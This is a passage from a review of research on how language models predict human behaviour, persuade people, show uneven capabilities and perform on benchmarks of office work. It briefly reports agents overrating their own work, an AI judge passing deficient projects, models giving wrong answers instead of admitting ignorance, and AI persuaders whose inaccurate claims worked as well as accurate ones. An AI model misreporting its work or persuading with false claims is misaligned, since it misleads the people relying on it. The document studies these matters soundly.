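| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Model with answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

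The hundreds of extra answers barely improved accuracy. They helped the model rank people, but only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.20. Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations because they compared answers across questions for each person. A model can do well on that measure just by predicting common preferences, such as nearly everyone liking honesty more than parking fines. For a company that wants to predict which customers will buy a product, the relevant measure is the correlation across people.

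The twins weren't especially good at predicting averages either. Their average answer to a question was typically about a third of a standard deviation from the human average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying roughly ten people.

They also found that the twins' answers varied less than the human answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the person it was meant to copy. They were closer still to those of a model given only the person's demographic facts. Two churchgoing Republicans of the same age and income would therefore tend to get similar twins, however much the two people disagreed.

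The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views. This could be an effect of the training text, since *Which Humans?* points out that people who write on the web are not a representative sample of humanity. It could also come from post-training, or from some groups giving more predictable answers.

One result suggests that the twins' answers drew on what psychologists have written about people. They showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected, in a classic experiment that many papers describe, but not in a new experiment designed to test the same thing. Peng and colleagues think the model had probably absorbed the published result. This is only one comparison, though they saw a similar tendency in some of their other studies. If they are right, a model trained on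 descriptions of the default effect can still fail to predict it in an unfamiliar situation.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but these newer models didn't help much. The team's best result, a correlation of 0.23, came from GPT-4.1 on a different setting. In November 2026, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* tested how well models could predict people's answers to a personality questionnaire from text those people had written. Many of the predictions stayed close to what a typical person would say, and low average error often hid this. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

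### What post-training adds

Most of these studies used models that had been through post-training, so the errors could come from the internet text or from post-training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by comparing base models with the assistants built from them. Each pair shares the same pretraining, so any difference between the two models must come from post-training.

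The researchers, from more than 35 institutions, first assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In one experiment, people saw strings of letters such as "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the string was an English word and another if it wasn't. A model reads the transcript up to each key press and gives a probability to each possible response. Its score is the usual penalty, which is larger the less probability it gave to what the person actually did. One participant rejected "seaplane", which is a real word, so a model does well on that item only if it gave the mistake a reasonable probability.

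Binz and colleagues tested three families of freely available models, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3, in various sizes. The base model predicted people's responses better than its post-trained version in almost every comparison, but the gap was small. They measured it as the difference between the two models' average penalties, divided by the typical spread of those penalties. It was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. By the usual convention, even 0.2 counts as small.

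The gap also seems to be growing. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same generations, the base models got better at predicting people, so they were still learning about human behaviour from pretraining. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that the gaps were largest for experiments on language (0.18) and reasoning (0.12), and smallest for economic games (0.06).

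Post-training may make models overconfident, but this could only partly explain why the post-trained models did worse. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer is penalised heavily when people's answers vary. However, the post-trained models' top answers also matched the participants' answers less often. An unfamiliar format doesn't explain the result either, because the post-trained models did even worse when the researchers put the transcripts in the chat format these models normally use.

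Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much larger gap in some situations and the opposite in others. They compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games, such as bargaining over money. The base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In bargaining, its correlation with people's decisions was typically 0.22 higher for the smallest models and 0.36 higher for the largest.

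But when people played a game only once, the post-trained model predicted their behaviour more accurately in 57 of 71 comparisons, and it did so in 62 of 90 when they chose between lotteries. Even in bargaining, post-trained models were more accurate for the first round, by 61 comparisons to 32, but less accurate for later rounds, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues explain that people's behaviour in simple one-off decisions is fairly close to what theory recommends. Once players have a history, they bluff and retaliate against stingy offers. Human raters tend to reward fair and cooperative answers, so post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of.

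The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where base models were ahead in every type of experiment, including risky choices. The results may differ because each transcript in Psych-201 includes the participant's earlier choices, even when the task is a series of lotteries.

A formula that Shapira and colleagues use shows how rewards could produce this shift. In the standard form of training on human ratings, the best possible model satisfies

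new probability of an answer ∝ base probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

where β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from the base model. Suppose that a base model of the sharing game correctly gives "nothing" and "half" a probability of 0.5 each. Suppose also that raters score "half" one point higher, and that β is 0.5. The weight on "half" is then multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and its probability rises to 0.88. The average gift rises from 25% to 44%, and the standard deviation falls from 25 points to about 16. A single reward for generosity has made the imaginary players both too generous and too alike. In practice, raters mostly score how an assistant behaves, and seldom its predictions of what strangers would do, so this explanation also requires the effect to carry over from one to the other.

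These studies imply that developers add part of the distortion after pretraining. If an assistant expects people to be too fair or too logical, that is therefore weak evidence that the text left something out. The text could still be partly responsible, because comparing the two models in a pair doesn't reveal errors they share. The best model in the Psych-201 study was a base model, Qwen2.5-72B. Its average penalty of 1.557 means it typically assigned a probability of about 0.21 to the response a person gave. Some experiments allow many responses, so it is hard to say how much of that uncertainty a better model could remove.

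Base models were also no better at using personal details. When Binz and colleagues put facts such as a participant's age, nationality and education before the transcript, predictions hardly changed for either kind of model. This may be because the transcripts already contained the person's earlier responses, which may have been more useful for prediction than facts like age. But together with the results on digital twins, the finding suggests that post-training is not the only reason models predict individuals poorly.

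Later training can also make a model better at predicting people, if that is its purpose. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) introduced a version of Llama trained on records of psychology experiments. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes the data, a forerunner of Psych-201 that contains 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. When the Psych-201 researchers tested Centaur on new tasks, they found that this training had improved its predictions by 0.28 on the scale they used for the gaps. That is about twice the amount by which training to reason had worsened other models' predictions. So training can correct at least some of what models get wrong about behaviour, once somebody has recorded the behaviour.

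*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur can't be a theory of the mind because it predicts behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. That is a reasonable objection to Centaur as psychology, but it doesn't make the predictions less accurate. Centaur also did worse than GPT-4.1 as a basis for digital twins, though Peng and colleagues say that how they presented the questions may have put Centaur at a disadvantage.

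### Persuasion without knowing the listener

AI systems persuade individuals surprisingly well, given how poorly they predict them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people argued for British policy proposals in text chats with strangers, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

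In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

Persuading someone seems to require mostly a large supply of factual claims, rather than an accurate model of that person, so these results don't seem to count against the argument about training text. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Inaccurate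 claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

In an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 participants, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models information about the participant, such as their existing views, made them only 0.43 points more persuasive. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two strategies that depend on understanding the listener, such as recasting an argument in terms of their moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. However, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the findings on tailoring as conflicting, and cites a study in which a personalised GPT-4 persuaded people more successfully than humans did.

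*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested the question more directly with a game that a persuader can't reliably win by listing facts. The persuader wants a listener to choose proposal A out of three. The listener is missing four facts about the proposals. Learning two of them would make A the listener's best choice, but learning all four would make B the best choice. In one version, the persuader can see what the listener knows and wants, and in the other, they have to ask. The researchers compared human persuaders with OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025. The table gives the share of games that each won.

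| Listener | o3, told what the listener knows and wants | People, told the same | o3, has to ask | People, have to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strictly rational program | 65% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| A person playing an assigned role | 66% | 35% | 51% | 34% |
| A person with their own views | 94% | 54% | 43% | 37% |

The program answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Against it, o3 did very well when it already had the information, but no better than chance when it had to find it out. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed twice as many facts. With human listeners, o3 asked almost no questions and still won about half the games. Moore and colleagues suggest that human listeners often said what they wanted without being asked, and may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

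The samples were small, particularly in the last row, where o3's 94% comes from 18 games. The failure against the program may also reflect poor planning more than poor understanding of people. But the experiment shows that a system can persuade people without first finding out what they know or want.

The human persuaders in the 2026 study don't seem to have gained much from reading their listeners either. They said that in most of their conversations they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Understanding the other person may bring little advantage in short chats between strangers. The shift in opinion also faded after a median of ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI systems and from 7.3 to 0.4 for people. Someone who has to win over a colleague usually needs the agreement to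 last longer than that, and often has to find out what the objection is before arguing against it. The version of Moore and colleagues' game in which the persuader has to ask questions is closer to that situation, though their results for o3 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

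## Are current systems savant-like, and is text the cause?

If the argument about training text is right, models should be brilliant at some things and poor at things most people find easy. There is now little doubt that they are brilliant at some things. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. In the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions from many academic subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the test was created because models already scored above 90% on popular older tests. The best model in early 2025 scored 8% on Humanity's Last Exam.

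Errors in the exam may explain some of the missing 26%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 of the exam's physics questions closely and found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or made no physical sense. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports flaws in all six physics tests that its experts audited. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the corrected questions in each set when it had four tries at each question.

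But a high score on the exam is poor evidence of ability at office work. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) points out that 41% of the questions are mathematics, and that the results are almost no help in judging which model is best at writing, managing projects or dealing with customers.

### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, some in text and some about pictures. One picture shows several mugs of coffee, and the model has to count the mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model has to give the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

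The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions in Google DeepMind's "Humanity's First Exam" correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants. The most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

Some of the fall to 86% is expected, because a model with a 97% chance of getting each question right has only an 89% chance of getting four in a row right, even if it has no particular weakness. All five models also succeeded on every family at least once in four tries, so they could do these tasks, but not every time.

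The exam doesn't measure how often models fail at easy things in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had trouble with. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and a human reviewer would find a failure absurd.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Weaknesses outside vision are harder to count. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), a professor of entrepreneurship, describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 several large, open-ended jobs. One was to recreate, in a form people would enjoy, a literature course with 6,000 pages of reading that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the finished website and thought it would have taken people months to make.

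But the first version was a joyless fifteen-week course with tests. When Mollick complained, Fable produced a children's game that involved ringing bells. When asked why a poem's rhythm or choice of words mattered, it wrote confident interpretations that took no account of what Auden had said about the poem. Fable fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but found none of them unprompted. These are one user's impressions, and Mollick wonders whether clearer instructions would have prevented some of the trouble, though a good designer would probably not have needed them to avoid making a fun course dull.

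### Is "savant" the right word?

Savant syndrome is a rare condition in which someone with a developmental disability or a brain injury has one ability far above the rest. The ability is usually in music, art, mental arithmetic or calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for any date). It can be so narrow that some calendar calculators are poor at ordinary arithmetic. Many savants need help with daily life.

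AI systems resemble savants in one way, which is that their skill at one task may not carry over to similar tasks. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that among people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, while AI systems can do very well on one problem and fail on another like it. An employer who hires a brilliant analyst can safely assume that she can count the mugs in a photograph. AI systems routinely break this pattern, to which savants are an exception among people.

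In most other respects the comparison is misleading. A savant has one outstanding ability and many weak ones, while Fable 5.2 is good at many things and has some odd weaknesses. It also turned a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console for Mollick and wrote six games for it. For another job, it planned a business that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments were about to pay for, and it read the public agendas of 201 governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students.

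Some of the unevenness also comes from measuring machines on a human scale. People call a task easy when most of them can do it without effort, and seeing feels effortless because the brain handles most of it unconsciously. On a scale based on what computers do easily, people would look like savants, because they can recognise a friend from behind in a crowd but hardly any can multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads.

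Tests designed for people can mislead in the other direction. Mitchell notes that bar exams are designed on the assumption that candidates haven't memorised a large part of the internet. The exam predicts who will make a good lawyer partly because people who can pass it usually have other abilities that lawyers need, but a model may pass without them. A profile that combines high scores on human exams with a collection of AI failures will therefore make the system's abilities look more uneven than they are.

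Mitchell also discusses the idea that language models are a cultural technology, more like a library or a printing press than a person. We wouldn't call a library savant-like because it had many books on number theory and none on calming an angry client. The comparison explains why a system might know a lot about one subject and nothing about another. But libraries don't prove theorems, so it doesn't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

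However, measuring AI systems on a human scale only partly explains why they look savant-like. A model that answers a question correctly and then gets a close variant wrong is inconsistent by any standard. The human scale also matters most in an office, even if it is unfair to machines, because people designed office work for other people.

### Gaps in text or rewards for what a program can check?

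Three causes could produce this profile, and each would lead to different failures. If the cause is gaps in text, models should be weak at whatever people seldom write about. They should also fail fairly consistently, because a model that never learned a fact will lack it on every try. If the cause is the rewards used in post-training, models should be weak where no program can check the result, however much people have written about the subject. If the cause is poor perception, models should fail questions about pictures but answer the same questions correctly when the pictures are described in words.

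Training rewards favour checkable work because they depend on reliable grading. Suppose a judge picks the better of two website designs 60% of the time. If judges make their mistakes independently, it takes about 65 of them for the majority to be right 95% of the time, while a proof checker only has to run once. If the judges share a taste for tidy, dull designs, adding more judges won't correct that bias.

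Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI systems' performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. As evidence, they cite their own trial of open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They describe the rejections as unambiguous, which matters because reviewers also reject many human papers.

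METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar difference. It rates tasks by how long they take people, and its original results showed that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models kept improving quickly at some kinds of work but were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR had the models design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful.

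These results fit the rewards explanation, but most also fit the text explanation, because programmers and mathematicians write down an unusually large share of their work. To separate the two, we need tasks that people write about at length but no program can check, or tasks that a program can check but people rarely write about.

| | A program can check the result | People have to judge the result |
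|---|---|---|
| People write about it at length | Mathematical proofs: very strong | Scoring philosophical arguments: worse than people |
| People write little about it | Games for an undocumented keyboard: worked first time | Estimating average ratings of American norms: very accurate |

Another of METR's tasks is scoring philosophical arguments. Models are worse at this than people, but a gap in the text is an unlikely reason, because philosophers have published a vast number of arguments and long explanations of what is wrong with one another's. The lack of an automatic check is a better explanation. The human scorers may also have shared standards that the models didn't, as Collins would expect of a small professional group.

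The keyboard example supports the same conclusion. Mollick could find no public instructions for turning the keyboard into a games console, so Fable read the code of the two apps that control it and worked out how to set the colour of each key. A model limited to what people had described should have had trouble with this, but Fable succeeded on the first attempt. However, this was only one trial, and people have written a great deal about programming in general.

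Neither explanation fits social norms well. People seldom write norms down and no program can check them, yet models accurately estimate Americans' ratings of them. Models probably learn norms from indirect evidence in stories and from human ratings in post-training. A short film that Fable made for Mollick from a single prompt is also a poor fit for both explanations. Mollick thought it was as good as a human expert could make with code alone, and no program can check whether a twist ending works. So models can become good at some things without automatic checks.

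Within software, checkability explains less than one might expect about which tasks are hard for AI. One analysis looked for features that made some of METR's earlier tasks unusually hard. GPT-5.4 graded each task on about 25 features, such as whether an agent could easily check its own score, and the analysis compared these grades with how much better or worse four models did than the task's length would predict. The only feature that made a clear difference, and only barely, was whether known methods were enough to solve the task.

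This is only weak evidence against the rewards explanation. A program could grade every task in the collection, so the analysis could not compare these tasks with ones that a program can't grade. It does suggest that agents' ability to check their own work matters less than people tend to assume.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also describes uneven performance inside AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks on the code that runs a finished model. Programmers write about both kinds of work, and automated tests can check much of the code in both. The harder tasks may have been longer or more intricate, which would explain the gap without any difference in written material or testing.

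The dull Auden course is a more typical weakness. People complain about boring courses all over the web, and Fable fixed the problem quickly once Mollick complained, so it must have had some of the relevant knowledge. Text may still have contributed. Finished websites are rarely published with their abandoned drafts, so a model would have seen few examples of a designer noticing that a draft was bad. The rewards explanation is simpler, because no program can check whether a course is enjoyable.

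### Weak eyes

Many of the lowest scores in the profile have nothing to do with knowledge of people. Visual perception caused 73% of the errors, and Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. We would expect this if the models misperceive the picture to begin with, because a model that sees only four of five mugs won't find the fifth by reasoning for longer. The exam is also a poor test of unwritten knowledge, since only 16 of its 544 questions tested common sense about the physical world.

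A harder visual test produced a much larger gap between people and models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 17 kinds of task, with five examples of each. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, with 10.6% correct, and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. In one task, counting tangled loops, the people got every example right and all six models got every example wrong. The models are a little older than the best ones of late 2026, but some were already very good at reasoning and programming.

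Weak vision could itself be partly due to what people leave out of their writing. To count the mugs at the front that have no steam, a model has to deal with position, number and absence. Kamath and colleagues found that web captions seldom mention these, so a model that learned to connect pictures with words from such captions had little training in the skills the question requires.

Captions are less likely to explain the failure on tangled loops. People solve that task by following each line with their eyes, and even a caption that gave the number of loops wouldn't show how to do this. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions in 21 categories, from reading text to tracking objects, but cautions that such failures don't show what caused them. To test whether gaps in captions contribute, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same pictures,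 one with ordinary captions and one with captions that mention position, number and absence.

Poor image recognition matters in office work, where much of the information is in charts and screenshots, and a model that misreads one may seem to lack common sense. But it can't explain why models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, because those arguments are text.

### Do models generalise worse than people?

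The rewards explanation also relies on the assumption that skills carry over only weakly from one kind of task to another. If learning to prove theorems also made a model better at design, its design skills wouldn't fall far behind even if developers rewarded only mathematics.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Sutskever described two students who both do very well at programming contests, one after practising for 10,000 hours and the other after 100. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student because developers collect every contest problem they can find, generate more, and train on all of them.

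Sutskever also suspects that developers get ideas for training tasks from the public tests they want to score well on. If so, the areas where models perform best partly reflect what developers chose to measure. A model might then score very high and still make the kind of mistake Sutskever describes, introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second.

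This explanation differs from the argument about text because it places the fault in how a network learns from its data, rather than in what the data leave out. Sutskever notes that a 15-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but wouldn't make the same mistakes. He describes pretraining data as the world "as projected by people onto text", and thinks it includes a lot of what people do and think. If he is right about generalisation, writing down a missing piece of office knowledge would fix the mistakes that depend on it but few others.

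Mitchell quotes Sutskever's claim and also blames the way models learn. She accepts that language captures an enormous amount about the physical and social worlds, but contrasts models with people, who are curious, act on the world and care about what happens. That contrast applies better to pretraining than to reinforcement learning, in which a model does act and get feedback, although only on tasks a developer has set.

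Sutskever's view is open to several objections. His comparison with a teenager leaves out what evolution contributed before birth, and he concedes that evolution may give people an edge. His comparison with students is also imperfect, because someone who spends 10,000 hours on contest problems has less time to learn anything else, whereas a developer can add other kinds of training to a model without removing the contest problems. In the interview, Patel raised the possibility of rewarding models for a wider range of tasks, including judging how best to improve a program.

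Events since the interview count against the broadest version of the claim, that a system can do only what it has practised. An AI system helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Fable succeeded with the keyboard without instructions. These successes show that models can go well beyond their training examples within a field, but both were in mathematics and programming, where developers provide the most practice. They are weaker evidence against the rewards explanation, which would be false if skill in one field improved judgement in another.

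More speculatively, Sutskever suggested that emotions help people to estimate how well things are going before they know the outcome. This may help explain why Fable didn't notice its own poor choices. In reinforcement learning, such an estimate is called a value function. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong. The simplest form of reinforcement learning doesn't use a value function, so a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade. Sutskever recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

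He is a better comparison for Fable than a savant, because his judgement was impaired while his general abilities were intact. But the comparison rests on one case recalled in conversation, and Fable's problem was different because it chose quickly and failed to recognise that it had chosen badly. Sutskever also acknowledged that a model might pick up a sense of how things are going from pretraining.

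### Weaknesses that have shrunk since 2025

When a weakness disappears quickly, how it disappeared is a clue to its cause. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Accuracy rose only modestly, so GPT-6 Astra didn't know many more of the answers, but it admitted much more often that it didn't know. Developers can reward that behaviour in post-training without adding new facts.

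Models have also improved on easy puzzles. Mitchell wrote in June 2026 that puzzling failures had not gone away, and gave the example of a sum about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Adding that five of the kiwis were "a bit smaller than average" doesn't change the total, but models did much worse on sums with irrelevant details like this. The models tested on those sums are now old. When Kelly and colleagues wrote their original questions in May and June 2026, at least one of five models got each question wrong. By November, the best models answered nearly all of the exam's questions correctly on a single try. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the five original models included a small, cheap one that was more likely to fail.

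What people write about everyday life can't have changed much in those few months, so the weaknesses that shrank probably weren't caused by information missing from text, unless developers supplied it in some other way. They may have done so, since people share models' ridiculous mistakes on social media and developers can write training examples to correct them. Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes of this kind when they chose their categories. Improvement on well-known mistakes is therefore poor evidence about weaknesses that nobody has publicised. In an office, these might include never asking whether an old client list is still in use.

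Mollick thinks the unevenness of the best models now lies more in taste and judgement, and that simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain it. Newer models don't always improve in these areas. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the analysis in long office tasks but worse on presentation. A change in post-training is a more plausible cause than a change in the training text, which seems unlikely to have had less in it about good presentation. Post-training can make a model worse at some things, as it did at predicting people's behaviour in psychology experiments.

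## How well do AI systems do white-collar work?

On tests of many kinds of white-collar work, AI systems' best scores from late 2026 range from under 8% to about 70%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Success can mean matching a paid professional on a design job, or getting through a whole day at a simulated company without a failure.

### Freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* measures how often AI agents can do jobs that freelancers have been paid to do. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers, bought samples of their past work and kept 240 projects after several rounds of checks. Each project consists of a brief, the necessary files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours. For one project, the client wanted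 a 3D model and realistic pictures of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone.

An agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The researchers considered marking each project against a detailed checklist, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

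| Date | Best agent so far | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) takes the November score from Anthropic's published comparisons, in which Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%. Some sources, such as The Decoder, give the July score as 16.1%. According to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report, American export controls had interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 projects, and it had scored 16.1% on those. The later figure of 15.8% presumably includes the remaining projects.

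The rise is due partly to better models and partly to changes in the agents' set-up. At the launch in 2025, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, had also added a critic, a separate agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. It did this because agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work. But two other models with the same kind of set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored only 8.3% and 6.3%, so the set-up alone can't explain Fable 5's result.

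Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* breaks down the failures by type. In 45.6% of failed projects the work was of poor quality, and some of it looked as if a child had made it. In 35.7% it was incomplete, with a video cut short or files missing. Another 17.6% had corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. The figures add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in several ways. They describe the agents of 2025, whose successes were mostly in audio work, logos and advertisements, written reports and finding data.

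Later models' failures can be harder to spot. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model that looked nothing like it. The Center for AI Safety displayed three of Fable 5's projects as examples and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work.

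Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center also built an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match the human verdicts on four older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge mostly ranked the models correctly, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it to catch the fake bathroom picture, and agents are still weak at using such software. This is a good reason to be wary of high scores on office tasks when another AI system marked the work.

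The index is an odd sample of white-collar work. Many of the projects involve graphic design, video, architecture or 3D modelling, which most office workers never do. The researchers left out physical work, work that takes a long time to evaluate, and jobs that require live contact with a client, such as tutoring and customer service. They also left out some programming that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser. Models are good at programming, so leaving some of it out may lower their score, while leaving out work with difficult clients may raise it.

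The Center found that AI agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that had taken a professional longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly. An employer who gives an AI system the short jobs and keeps the long ones for staff may therefore be dividing the work badly.

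### Short tasks with full instructions

Models score much better on short written tasks than on whole projects. In GDPval, a test from OpenAI, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's on tasks that come with full instructions. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as near human parity on GDPval, whose tasks they said include writing, web search and administrative work. Yet the best agent on their own index matched a professional on only 2.5% of projects. Both results can be right, because an agent may write a good memo but be unable to animate a one-minute advertisement.

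If two equally skilled people do the same task and the judges never declare a tie, each will win about half the comparisons, so parity means winning about half the time. Similarly, evaluators for the Remote Labor Index would surely find some of a second professional's work worse than the original, so the human score would be below 100%. The originals may also be better than average, since the freelancers were experienced and were supplying samples of their own work.

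In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and the Remote Labor Index for Epoch AI. They expect progress on both benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But they argue that even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, gathered the files and written the instructions, which is a large part of the work in many offices.

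The largest of these studies, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of models' work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the American government's catalogue of occupations. The tasks take people about an hour and a half. Models succeeded at roughly 60% of them in the second quarter of 2024 and at more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

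The researchers chose only tasks that a language model could attempt in text, which leaves out meetings, phone calls and much else, so the result doesn't mean that AI could do 70% of office work. The standard, "minimally sufficient quality", is also lower than in the Remote Labor Index. An adequate first draft could meet it without being as good as a paid professional's work. Mertens and colleagues predict that if recent trends continue, models will complete most text-based tasks to this standard by 2030, with a success rate between 88% and 97%.

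The prediction is reasonable as an extrapolation. Success rates of 60% and 70% correspond to odds of 1.5 to 1 and 2.3 to 1, so the odds grew by a little over half in 15 months. At that pace, they would reach about 13 to 1, a success rate of 93%, by the middle of 2030. This assumes that the remaining failures are no harder to fix than the ones models have already overcome, which nobody can know in advance.

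### A day at a simulated company

Office workers also have to juggle duties, follow company rules and get what they need from colleagues. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether agents can do this without supervision. The agent works one nine-hour day at each of 56 simulated companies, with nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. The handbook contains 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

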